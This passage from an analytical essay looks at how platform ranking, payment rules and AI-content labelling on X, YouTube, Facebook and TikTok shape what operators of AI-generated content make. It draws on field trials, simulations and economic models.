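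Elsewhere, Meta more openly encourages people to seek reach. The journalist Christoph Schwaiger reports in Tom's Guide's *Clickbait evolved into AI slop* that Facebook sent him a notification inviting him to use Manus, an AI tool owned by Meta, to "create engaging content". Such invitations give creators both a tool and a goal for using it.

Google is in a similar position, since it owns both the video model Veo and YouTube. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* argues that YouTube's AI tools served the roughly 1% of users who create videos, Sora the 9% who edit or pass them on, and Vibes the 90% who only watch. If so, YouTube's tools mainly help creators compete for an existing reward in an existing feed. YouTube still runs that feed and has limited payments for AI copies of other creators' work, though this limit does not change what Veo will generate.

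A company that owns a feed could also use it to shape its model. The research firm Sacra notes in *Why Sora failed* (2026) that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou, which make three leading video models, each own a large video platform. Sacra counts both the videos and records of how people engaged with them as training data. A company with such records could train a generator to make what people watch longest, much as Meta trained AdLlama on clicks. Sacra offers no evidence that any of the three has done so, and learning from popular videos is not the same as maximising watch time.

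Kuaishou also shows that a company with its own generator doesn't necessarily favour AI videos. It owns Kling, yet the recommender on its Local Life channel held back videos made with the company's AI tool. A platform that sells advertising needs people to keep watching, whichever tool made the video.

### Audiences and operators with their own aims

A rival explanation is that operators make what audiences want, and the recommender only relays that demand. Deidre Popovich, a marketing professor at Texas Tech University, told Tom's Guide that people tend to engage with content that is emotionally engaging and easy to process, even if they don't necessarily enjoy it. Clickbait and chain emails spread before video generators existed. Stratechery's author found Vibes "genuinely compelling", and Meta's growth figures suggest that others did too.

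Hutchinson is more doubtful about demand. In *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (2026), he lists restrictions on AI content at almost every large platform and concludes that the companies overestimated their users' enthusiasm for it. Both views could be right about different people, or about the same people at different times. Someone may watch an AI video to the end and still want fewer of them in her feed.

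Audience demand is also part of the reward, so it is not a completely separate explanation. An angry post gets replies because some readers want to reply, but the platform decides whether a reply counts as much as one like or as much as 54. The ghost creator's dashboard and Abhishek's tally of reactions measured demand after a recommender had chosen who would see each post. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, so at least some of the reward for those tweets came from the platform's choice of what to count.

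Other operators have aims that don't come from a platform. The people behind Uncle Spam seem to have wanted political influence, and the group behind Dean.Bot wanted a candidate to win. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research finding that money is a main motive for making sexual deepfakes, alongside curiosity, power and revenge. Such people try to maximise the value they place on the output plus whatever the platform gives them. They may follow engagement metrics to reach more people, but a lower payment wouldn't make a propagandist switch to an unrelated subject.

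Cutting the reward should therefore work best on people like the Pakistani operator of Britain Today, who said he knew only that he was getting views. If he was telling the truth, a different ranking could have led him to post about another subject, such as gardening. But if audience demand explains most of what he made, changing the ranking would do little, because British readers who wanted anti-Muslim posts would still find and share them.

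## Would changing what the feed rewards change what is made?

If operators make what the ranking score rewards, a platform could change what they make by changing the score. Researchers have tested several alternatives to engagement ranking on real users, but nearly all of these trials measured the effect on people who read the feed. There is much less evidence about how a new ranking affects the people who post to it.

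### Five alternatives to engagement ranking

Bridging ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree. Suppose a platform has two political groups of 1,000 people each, and its bridging score is the lower of the two groups' like counts:

| Post | Likes from group A | Likes from group B | Sum of likes | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on group B's party | 300 | 10 | 310 | 10 |
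| Fair summary of a tax dispute | 120 | 100 | 220 | 100 |
| Monkey doing housework | 150 | 150 | 300 | 150 |

The attack has the most likes but the lowest bridging score, and another 100 likes from group A wouldn't raise that score. To raise it, the maker would have to please group B. But the monkey's relative lead over the tax summary is now larger than before. A platform that wants better political posts, not just fewer, would have to compare political posts only with one another.

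Some systems called "bridging" score the text itself for signs of compassion, curiosity or reasoning instead of counting approval from each side. These systems may be easier to exploit, because a maker can change her text much more easily than she can win over her opponents.

To rank by stated preference, a platform can survey users about some posts, train a model to predict their answers, and add the predictions to the ranking score. Milli and colleagues simulated a simple version of this with Twitter users' own ratings.

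A platform can also demote hostile posts, usually with software that classifies their text. X has written a cruder rule, which Mick found switched off in its public code. The rule would apply a 70% cut to a stranger's post that gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern X labels "negativity". An operator could escape it by attracting more likes.

Limits on very frequent posters, like those in the diversified feed on Bluesky, reduce the gain from each extra post. Chronological order instead gives every extra post another place in the feed. If someone follows a friend who posts once a day and an operator who posts 50 times, the operator gets 50 of the 51 places in her feed. Generative models make those 50 posts easy to produce, although a feed limited to followed accounts would keep the operator from reaching strangers.

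### Effects on viewers

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, a browser extension changed the feeds of people who used these sites on a computer. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The final sample was 9,386 people.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
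| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | -0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
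| Add News | Added posts from 95 news sources, up to 15% of the feed | -0.044 standard deviations |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th, and the best two rankings would move them to about the 48th. People also rated each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the gap between their ratings of their own side and the other side shrank by about 1.5 points. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades.

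Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the combined result passed the usual 5% test of significance. If the rankings had no effect on anything, at least one of ten independent outcomes would still pass that test about 40% of the time. But all five rankings changed polarisation in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Google's Jigsaw unit built the software behind the two "Uprank" rankings and partly funded the tests of both.

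Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to the invented bridging score, and it had no significant effect. But it used a language model's estimate of what each party's supporters would value, so the trial provides little evidence about ranking by actual approval from both sides.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter experiment on X that focused on hostile posts. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and classified a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days of observation, the researchers spent a week moving hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and adding them to others'. *Science* published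 a version of the study in 2025.

Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on the same scale of 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. These opposite results are good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in their emotions.

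### Do calmer feeds lose users?

A platform is unlikely to adopt a ranking that drives people away. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found some reason for platforms to worry about this. For six weeks, a browser extension hid rude or hateful text from some of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, removing about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

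These users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If viewers move like this, an operator who publishes on several platforms could keep part of her audience after one of them demotes her posts.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post again than a similar neutral one, but profanity made no clear difference. So people can click on a post they would have preferred not to see.

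Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often they liked and reposted. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds and of Reddit by 12, but increased use of X by 19. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between social benefit and engagement. X's own ranking may not have been the best one for keeping people on the site.

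The Facebook results are in the same direction, but the hiding experiment had a larger effect, possibly because it removed toxic comments entirely, along with some of the arguments people came to read. By contrast, moving a post down the feed leaves it available to anyone who scrolls far enough.

Across the five rankings, people reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both replaced some content from accounts people had chosen to follow. Ranking bridging posts higher and toxic ones lower had no significant effect on these reports.

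Dropping personalised ranking altogether can have a much bigger downside. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian platform that showed some users randomly selected posts. Their time on the platform fell by 35%, or 2.5 hours a month, and they saw 27% fewer toxic posts. Their time fell by more than their toxic views, so they saw about 12% more toxic posts per hour. They also shared toxic posts at a higher rate than other users, which offset part of the reduction.

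Chronological feeds have not reduced affective polarisation either. Stray and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect, and the later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues also found none.

### X's boost for replies to friends

The largest claimed improvement comes from X's change to its reply predictor. In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the company had multiplied predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends. He said this had reduced rage-bait by an order of magnitude, or about 90%, according to 404 Media.

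Suppose a user has a 3% chance of replying to a stranger's angry post and a 0.5% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. X's August weight for a reply was 5, so the angry post gets 0.15 points from predicted replies and the photo gets 0.025. A 15-fold boost raises the photo to 0.375, which puts it above the angry post.

Bier didn't publish data, define rage-bait or describe a comparison group. There is better evidence that X made a change of this kind. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported a related change in July. In late 2026, Mick read a reply between people who follow each other as worth 20 points, about 28 times as much as a like.

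The blog post *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) gives a rough idea of the effect on one feed. Posts from followed accounts made up 27% of the blogger's feed in April and 37% after X's change, so posts from other accounts fell from 73% to 63%, a reduction of about 14%. If rage-bait had been spread evenly among the posts from other accounts, it would also have fallen by about 14%, far less than 90%.

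Other feeds may have changed more. One user quoted in the blog post estimated that 90% of the posts in their feed now came from followed accounts. If that share had also started at 27%, the share from other accounts would have fallen by 86%, close to Bier's figure.

The boost for friends' posts may also have weakened the loop that Epstein and colleagues described, in which people reply to posts they object to and then get more of them. But it doesn't change how strangers' posts rank relative to each other, so an angry post from one stranger could still rank above a calm one from another. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), the reporter writes that their feed didn't seem to have improved as Bier said it had. One reporter's impression is weak evidence, but there is little more evidence for Bier's claim.

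Bier's claim, even if it is right, is about what people saw. A 90% fall in views of rage-bait would give its makers a strong reason to do something else, but X has published nothing about whether they did.

### Does ranking cause the problem at all?

The effects on polarisation in these trials were small, possibly because engagement ranking isn't the main cause of what people dislike about social media. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue for this explanation using a simulated network of 500 users. GPT-4o-mini simulated each user from a profile in a US election survey. The users could write about news headlines, repost others' posts, and follow one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from followed accounts and five popular posts from strangers.

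About 92% of follows among the simulated users linked people in the same political group. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80% of the followers. More partisan users also got slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes. Chronological order spread attention more evenly, cutting the top account's followers from 203 to 56 on average, but it strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. Ranking strangers' posts by signs of empathy and reasoning weakened that link and raised the share of follows between groups from about 8% to 13%, but it also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. The other changes had little effect on partisanship.

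Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is that reposts determine whom people discover and follow. If people repost what provokes them, partisan users gain followers, and their next posts reach even more people. This can happen even if no recommender favours partisan content.

This simulation didn't measure hostility, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that hostility would survive the end of engagement ranking. It can't be inferred from partisanship, since a strongly partisan user can be polite. The standard version also included engagement ranking, because half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, although Larooij and Törnberg describe it as free of such ranking. Chronological order and some of the other changes removed that ranking.

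The simulated users may also behave differently from people. A language model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real one would, because the profile gives it little other information. Larooij and Törnberg got similar basic patterns from two other models, but those models could share the same bias. The researchers warn that such simulations are hard to check against reality, and they present their findings as a starting point.

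Later work is mixed on how far to trust this method. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated 13,835 users and compared the effect of adding news to their feeds with the effect in an earlier experiment on people. The two effects had the same direction, and were similar in size after adjusting for how much news each study added. But when they put two news posts at or near the top of a 40-post feed, news attracted 41% of the simulated users' actions, compared with 1% in the unchanged feed. They had no human experiment to check that result against, and a language model that reads a whole feed at once may give too much weight to the first few items.

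Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users wrote about the news in character and had no income or audience target. This is the more serious limitation for the question of what people make. A simulated operator who switched from politics to monkeys when her view count fell might have produced quite different results.

### Makers kept the old reward

The trials on real people have the same gap. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a figure of about 611 million X users in April 2024. Even if everyone in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had used X, they would have been fewer than one in 60,000 of its users. An operator whose angry posts lost all of these viewers would hardly notice and would have no reason to write anything different.

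Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because politicians, journalists and other creators would adapt to it, but their trial couldn't test this.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that when the extension hid toxic posts from participants, the participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Other people could still see and reward what participants wrote, so this wasn't a response to a new reward. Participants may have copied a calmer norm or had fewer insults to answer. Neither explanation would give a professional operator who posts for views a reason to change.

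To learn how makers respond, researchers need cases where a platform changed the ranking for everybody. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied German newspapers after Facebook began favouring good-quality news in 2013 and 2014. Compared with their print editions, the newspapers posted about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook. This changed what they supplied to the feed, though they may have posted more of their existing political articles rather than reported more politics.

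*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) examined a change in the other direction. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in people's feeds. Shen compared print and online headlines for the same articles in major US newspapers, and scored each headline's political slant by whether it used phrases more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

Within three weeks, average views per post fell by about 27%, while engagement per view hardly changed. Online headlines also moved closer to their print versions. Before the announcement, each extra unit of slant in a print headline went with a gap of 0.71 units between print and online, compared with 0.41 afterwards. The newspapers didn't post less often, and the emotional tone of their headlines didn't change.

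Shen thinks editors had been adding slant to win reach and stopped when slant brought less of it. His model of the news market implies that changes to the ranking could remove about 90% of the added slant. But online headlines can move closer to print without becoming milder. In another of his regressions, the online headlines of articles with slanted print headlines became more slanted, relative to those of other articles. The result is therefore better evidence that newspapers respond quickly to Facebook than that they became more moderate. The change in the gap was also smaller over four weeks than over three, so it may not have lasted.

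Newspapers may adapt more slowly than an operator who only has to change a prompt, because they have reputations to protect and staff who cover particular subjects. No published trial has changed the ranking score for makers of AI content and then measured what they made.

### AI content made for the new score

A new ranking could be much more effective than the trials suggest if makers adapt to it. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts that people see are hostile, and a new ranking cuts this to 10. If makers then find that hostility is no longer rewarded and produce half as much of it, viewers might see only about 5. A trial that changed a few thousand people's feeds would measure only the fall from 20 to 10.

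Operators could also cancel the benefit by learning to write hostile posts that the classifier rates as calm. Viewers could then see 20 again, but the platform's own measurements would still show 10 or fewer because they depend on the same classifier.

Generative models make this kind of evasion easy. Even if a classifier catches 90% of hostile drafts, an operator who can test drafts on it, or on a similar classifier, can keep generating them until one gets through, without knowing how the classifier works. She could also ask the model to add a sympathetic anecdote and a line of reasoning before the condemnation. The software in the Bluesky experiment labelled some posts of this kind constructive.

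*CHASE* (2026) simulated a related process. One language model ranked documents, another repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank well became less closely related to judged quality, even though the ranking model never changed. The size and form of the effect varied a good deal between subjects. The simulation was about AI search rather than social feeds, but several rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also depended on a language model's judgement of text, so they could have the same weakness.

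Large volumes of such content could crowd out better work even if each item only just passes the test. In a simple model in *After One-Click Video*, the supply of new videos triples, and all the extra ones are designed to do just well enough with their first viewers to pass. Good videos then make up only about 7% of the videos the recommender promotes most widely. The model's assumption that every added video passes is extreme, so 7% is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

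Scores based on real approval from opposing groups should be harder to exploit than scores based on text. An operator can add compassionate phrases to an attack on immigrants, but she can't easily get immigrants' supporters to like it. She might still use fake accounts to supply the missing likes, or post something false that pleases everyone. The invented heart-warming stories about British politicians that Full Fact found on Facebook could do well under many bridging scores, since these don't measure whether a story is true.

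X's boost for friends has a different weakness. Operators could follow large numbers of people in the hope that some follow back, and the recommender would treat those who did as friends. This would take longer than rewriting a post, and it would work poorly for a new account that depends on strangers.

Many operators might switch to harmless content that already pays well, such as the monkey doing housework, rather than attempt evasion. Viewers would then see less hostility but just as much AI slop. The score would reduce the slop only if it also penalised content that people watch but don't value. Ranking by stated preference might do that, if people say they don't want the monkey videos. On Kuaishou, AI videos made up a slightly smaller share of the feed when it was ranked by the whole population's responses rather than each person's own, but that comparison didn't measure whether anyone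 made fewer of them.

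## Would changing payment rules, labels or removal change what is made?

A platform can change what operators gain from their posts without changing how it ranks them. It can refuse to pay for some posts, label posts as AI-generated, or remove accounts. Pay should matter most to people like the Pakistani operator of Britain Today, who seems to have posted mainly for money.

But a general pay cut hurts conventional creators more than makers of AI slop. In the invented example, the AI video costs $1 and earns $10, so a 40% cut still leaves a profit of $5. The conventional video costs $100 and earns $100, so the same cut causes a loss of $40. To discourage slop without driving out other creators, a platform has to distinguish slop from other videos, and most of the recent payment rules are attempts to do that.

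### What X has paid for

X has changed the basis of its payments three times since 2023:

| From | What X pays for | What this makes profitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Advertisements shown among the replies to a post | Posts that start long arguments |
| October 2024 | Engagement from Premium (paying) subscribers | Posts that subscribers react to |
| January 2026 | Subscribers' views of a post in their home feed | Whatever the ranking shows to many subscribers, copied or not |
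| September 2026 | The same views, but only for original posts | Original commentary, including angry commentary |

X's first programme required 15 million views in three months, according to YugaTech. A post earned its author nothing if people read it without opening the replies, so a post that started a quarrel could earn more than a widely read piece of news. MediaPost's *X Ends Ad-Revenue Share For Creators, Focuses On Premium User Payouts* reports that X then dropped the link to advertisements and set aside up to 25% of subscription payments for creators. Under the new rules, angry replies from subscribers presumably still counted as engagement.

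In January 2026, X stopped paying directly for replies and more than doubled the pool of money, as it announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026). Because only views in the home feed now counted toward payment, the change should have hurt anyone who used a chatbot to reply under famous people's posts. But replies could still earn money indirectly. X's ranking gave them more weight than likes, so an operator who picked a fight could still get more of the home feed views that X paid for.

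By April, X was cutting pay for some of the posts this system had made profitable. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that clickbait was "flooding the timeline", according to EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators*. Verdict reports that X cut payments to 60% for accounts that mostly collect other people's posts, and planned to cut them by another 20% in the next payment cycle. That would leave 40% or 48% of the original rate, depending on how X calculated the second cut. X also cut pay for accounts that put "BREAKING" on nearly every post.

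TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X was punishing behaviour its own programme had encouraged, since creators needed 5 million views in three months to qualify. X hadn't publicly defined clickbait. Creators can't easily adjust if they don't know which posts will lose money, so a vague rule may affect their income more than their content.

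### Does "original" exclude AI content?

X closed the old programme to new members in August and began replacing it on 8 September. Under the rules of the *Original Content Rewards Program*, X counts each subscriber's view of a post once, and only if at least half of the post is visible. A creator needs 500,000 home-feed views from verified users in 90 days. X won't pay for copied posts, compilations that add little, posts with a helpful Community Note (a correction written by users), or posts that somebody "created or posted using automated means".

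The last of these could exclude a lot of AI content, but the rules don't specify whether it covers a chatbot's draft that a person reads and posts by hand. They define original content as something the creator has "personally created", which is just as ambiguous.

The rule on copying may even encourage people to use generative models. An aggregator can no longer earn from pasting other people's posts, even if she changes a word or two. But if she asks a language model to turn each post into new commentary, the results may pass as original, and X would then pay her for them.

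The rules also don't exclude rage-bait as such. Commentary on the news qualifies if it reflects the author's own perspective, and Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators* reports that X wouldn't confirm what kind of content it wants to discourage. The programme isn't open in Pakistan, but it is open in Morocco, North Macedonia and Sri Lanka, where journalists have found operators who posted about American or British politics.

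X has published no comparison of what creators posted before and after any of these changes, so their effect on output is unknown. An executive at the media company NowThis, speaking to Digiday, expected publishers to start posting regularly on X again because the income would be "passive" and take little effort. This suggests that the new money may attract existing material as well as new work.

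### How YouTube defines mass production

YouTube has long refused to pay channels that publish nearly the same video over and over. In July 2025, it renamed this rule from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content", and a year later it replaced that label with three categories. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports that only the wording changed.

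Still, the new wording tells creators more. In June 2026, YouTube's policy page said a channel could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell that its content differed from video to video. The current page adds that each video should have creative, educational or other value. It excludes "emotionally manipulative formulas", such as repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress, and AI characters who pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics. The June page had no such categories, so creators could hardly have learned these rules there, even if reviewers were already applying them.

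This policy seems to cover several kinds of AI slop. YouTube won't pay for videos that repeat the same situation and ending, which could include a channel where cute pets always defeat wild animals. But the rule on AI experts wouldn't cover the network of ghost creators, because its hosts were real actors reading scripts.

Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, says the rules for joining the site's payout programme apply whichever tools a creator uses, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. These rules don't determine whether a channel's videos can stay on the site. Reviewers judge the channel as a whole. A suspended creator has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days.

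An operator can try to comply with the policy by asking a model for more varied stories. That might produce better videos, or just superficial changes, such as the same monkey in different kitchens. Scripts are easy to vary when a language model writes them, so the policy depends on whether reviewers can recognise the template the videos share. Reviewers can't watch every video, and may concentrate on a channel's newest and most-viewed ones.

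YouTube is also raising the threshold for payment. It announced that from February 2027, new channels will need 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s creator partner rules favor scale as Shorts payouts get stricter* notes that this doubles the current requirement and reports that creators will need 10 million Shorts views every 90 days, about 111,000 a day, to keep earning from Shorts.

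Suppose one operator runs 20 channels that each get 1 million Shorts views in 90 days, and another gets 20 million on a single channel. Their total views are the same, but only the second would be paid for Shorts. The rule therefore discourages operators from spreading videos across many small channels. It would hardly affect a monkey channel with 2 billion views, and it would exclude many people who make their own videos for a small audience.

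### Sixteen channels and the faceless creators

In January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, as Constantin reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026). YouTube says that Shorts now gets more than 200 billion views a day, so the 16 channels' lifetime total is about what Shorts gets in 34 minutes.

EMARKETER links the removals to the policy on inauthentic content, although under that policy YouTube normally stops payment and leaves the videos up. YouTube reserves termination for exceptional cases. The rule YouTube applied matters to other operators because they may take more risks if they expect to lose only their income than if they expect to lose the channel and its subscribers.

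Nobody has published an account of what the operators of these channels did next. YouTube forbids people who have lost a channel from starting another to get around the penalty. An operator who kept her prompts and scripts could still rebuild quickly if YouTube didn't recognise her, but she would have to find a new audience.

The campaign against slop has also brought complaints from "faceless" creators, who make videos themselves but never appear on camera. Constantin writes that they told reporters the recommender now favours channels with visible hosts. YouTube's policy gives them some reason to worry, because a whole channel may lose its income if reviewers can't clearly tell that its creator made the content. YouTube suggests appearing in the video as one way to show that reused material has been changed enough.

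When most channels are legitimate, even fairly accurate reviewers can penalise many of them by mistake. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 channels mass-produce AI videos. If reviewers catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will penalise 4,500 mass-produced channels and 4,750 legitimate ones. YouTube hasn't published its error rates, so the real proportions could be much better or worse.

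YouTube has begun testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. The ratings could help the company find videos that people watch but don't value. But viewers may mistake a plain human-made slideshow for AI and miss a convincing fake. Critics also suspect Google could use the answers to train its own video models.

### Payment on TikTok and Instagram

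TikTok's payout programme requires 10,000 followers in addition to its view threshold, according to the Daily Dot. The follower requirement delays payment to an operator who opens dozens of new accounts, but it may also give qualifying accounts a resale value.

Gutelle's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* reports that Instagram ranks original content higher and penalises accounts that reupload other people's posts without permission. These rules change a post's reach rather than its rate of pay. A similar rule on Facebook could have reduced the reach of Britain Today's copied protest videos, but not necessarily of its AI images, which were new even if they repeated an existing message.

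### What happens when creators lose their pay?

The best measurement is still a study from before generative video, which found that German YouTube channels uploaded less after losing their pay. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues think that losing partner status also mattered, because they found that lost income couldn't explain why the effect differed between mainstream and niche creators, or between experienced and newer ones.

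An operator who runs a monkey channel for income may care less about that status than a hobbyist does. But an operator with no other source of income would probably stop once the channel no longer pays, whereas a hobbyist may keep making videos for fun. The German study therefore doesn't show how much AI slop would disappear if YouTube stopped paying for it.

Many creators have other income. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) found that creators of problematic content, who risk losing YouTube's payments, widely use other ways to make money from their channels. In the first year after a channel adopted such a method, its output rose by an average of 43%. The new income may not have caused the rise, because creators may look for more income when they are already planning to expand. Still, the findings suggest that creators may have a reason to keep publishing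 even if a platform stops paying them.

AI operators have similar options. Xiaonan sold classes and prompts alongside his TikTok videos, and Geeth Sooriyapura ran an academy. If a platform stops paying such people, they can still use it to reach an audience for their lessons. X's new programme won't pay for posts devoted to earning money from the platform, but people can still publish them to attract students.

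### Who has to label AI content?

Labels show viewers how an operator made a post and let them react, but don't directly change what she earns. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the policies of 40 social platforms between April and June 2025. Eighteen had rules or systems for disclosing or labelling AI content, and 14 of these asked users to do it themselves.

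The largest platforms asked for disclosure mainly when content looked real. YouTube required it for altered or synthetic scenes that a viewer could easily mistake for real people, places or events, but not for animation or obvious fantasy. Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok had similar rules. Under these rules, a generated video of a monkey in a dress cooking dinner might not need a label.

These rules also usually covered only pictures, sound and video, not text, so an operator could have a chatbot write a hundred angry posts about parking charges without labelling any of them. A few smaller sites went further. Medium, which hosts essays, required labels for AI text and kept fully AI-generated articles out of its recommendations.

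Thirteen platforms said they added labels automatically. Most of those that described their methods looked for watermarks or other data that image and video generators attach to their output. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal if their own work had been labelled as AI. Five platforms threatened penalties for repeatedly hiding AI use, but most simply added the missing label.

X had no general disclosure rule in this study, but since March 2026 it has suspended creators from its payout programme for 90 days if they post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated. A second offence ends their payments permanently. This gives creators a financial reason to disclose, but only for videos of armed conflict.

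### Do labels cost creators money?

YouTube and Spotify both say that disclosing AI use doesn't in itself reduce reach, and YouTube says it doesn't affect eligibility for payment either (Cao, 2026, *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*). If that's true, a label can reduce earnings only by making people less willing to watch or engage.

Cao argues that this leaves human creators vulnerable. When checking how someone made a work costs more than the check is worth, a platform will reward all works equally, at their average value. Suppose careful human work is worth $100 to viewers and costs $80 to make, while AI work is worth $20 and costs almost nothing. If humans make half the works, the average value is $60, so human creators lose $20 on each piece. As some of them leave, the average falls and more leave.

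This argument fits platforms poorly if viewers can see the difference in quality. YouTube doesn't pay every video the average rate, so the careful video earns more if people watch it for longer, even though YouTube doesn't ask how its creator made it. The argument is stronger where quality is hard to see, as with health advice that sounds equally convincing whether or not it is right.

People sometimes react badly to disclosure. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reviews several experiments. In one, customers responded about equally well to human and chatbot sales agents, but bought significantly less once they knew the agent was a chatbot. In others, brands that disclosed AI use lost favour, especially if AI had replaced people completely. But disclosing that a voice was cloned didn't always reduce trust.

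These experiments mostly concern sales and brands, where people care who is advising them. Someone watching a generated video of a monkey washing dishes already knows it isn't real, so a label may make no difference. Viewers would learn more from a label on a fake news report, but whoever made the report has more reason to leave the label off.

### A model of honest labelling

Wu and colleagues modelled when creators would admit to using AI. In their model, each creator makes one item, either by hand or with AI. Viewers value AI content less if it carries a label, and even less if they discover that its creator hid the use of AI. The platform detects AI with limited accuracy and can penalise creators it catches.

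Suppose a human video brings in $100 and costs $50 to make, while an equally good AI video costs $10. The platform keeps 30% of revenue and detects 60% of AI videos. A label halves an AI video's revenue, and revenue falls by another fifth if viewers learn that the creator hid the use of AI.

| Creator's choice | Average revenue | Profit after commission and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the video by hand | $100 | $20.00 |
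| Use AI and disclose it | $50 | $25.00 |
| Use AI and hide it, no penalty | $64 | $34.80 |
| Use AI and hide it, $30 penalty if caught | $46 | $22.20 |

Without a penalty, the creator earns the most by hiding her AI use. A $30 penalty makes disclosing it more profitable than hiding it. But if her audience dislikes AI enough that a label removes 80% of the revenue, she would earn only $4 by disclosing and about $12 by hiding, so with the same penalty she would make the video by hand. A disclosure rule can therefore change what people make as well as how they describe it.

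Creators as a group lose money from such a rule. In this example, if the platform labelled only the AI content it detected and didn't ask creators to disclose AI use, the first creator would earn $39, because nobody could accuse her of breaking a rule.

Wu and colleagues found that mandatory disclosure is most profitable for the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. If AI content is poor, few creators use it anyway. If it is very good, labels put viewers off videos they would otherwise have enjoyed, and the platform profits most if it stops penalising creators who hide their use of AI. A company that cares only about profit may therefore lose interest in labels as AI video improves, just as fakes become harder to spot.

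Several of the model's assumptions favour the platform or the creator. It assumes that human creators who are wrongly flagged can correct the mistake for free, whereas Gao and colleagues found few ways to appeal against a label. It also assumes that viewers fully trust every unlabelled item, even if they know that many are AI-generated. Since each creator makes only one item, the model can't show whether labels would reduce mass production. It hasn't been tested on data from a platform.

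### Paying for what AI rarely makes

Chaimanowong proposes a payment rule that doesn't require the platform to detect AI. The platform adds a fixed bonus to any item that earns more than a certain amount, however its creator made it.

This relies on AI content being less varied than human content. In the model, AI users can't fully control what they get. A generator asked for a dog with a tennis ball will mostly produce common breeds. Viewers who want an unusual breed then have too little to choose from, so a picture of that breed earns more. A human creator who likes the breed can supply it, but only if the higher income makes it worth her effort.

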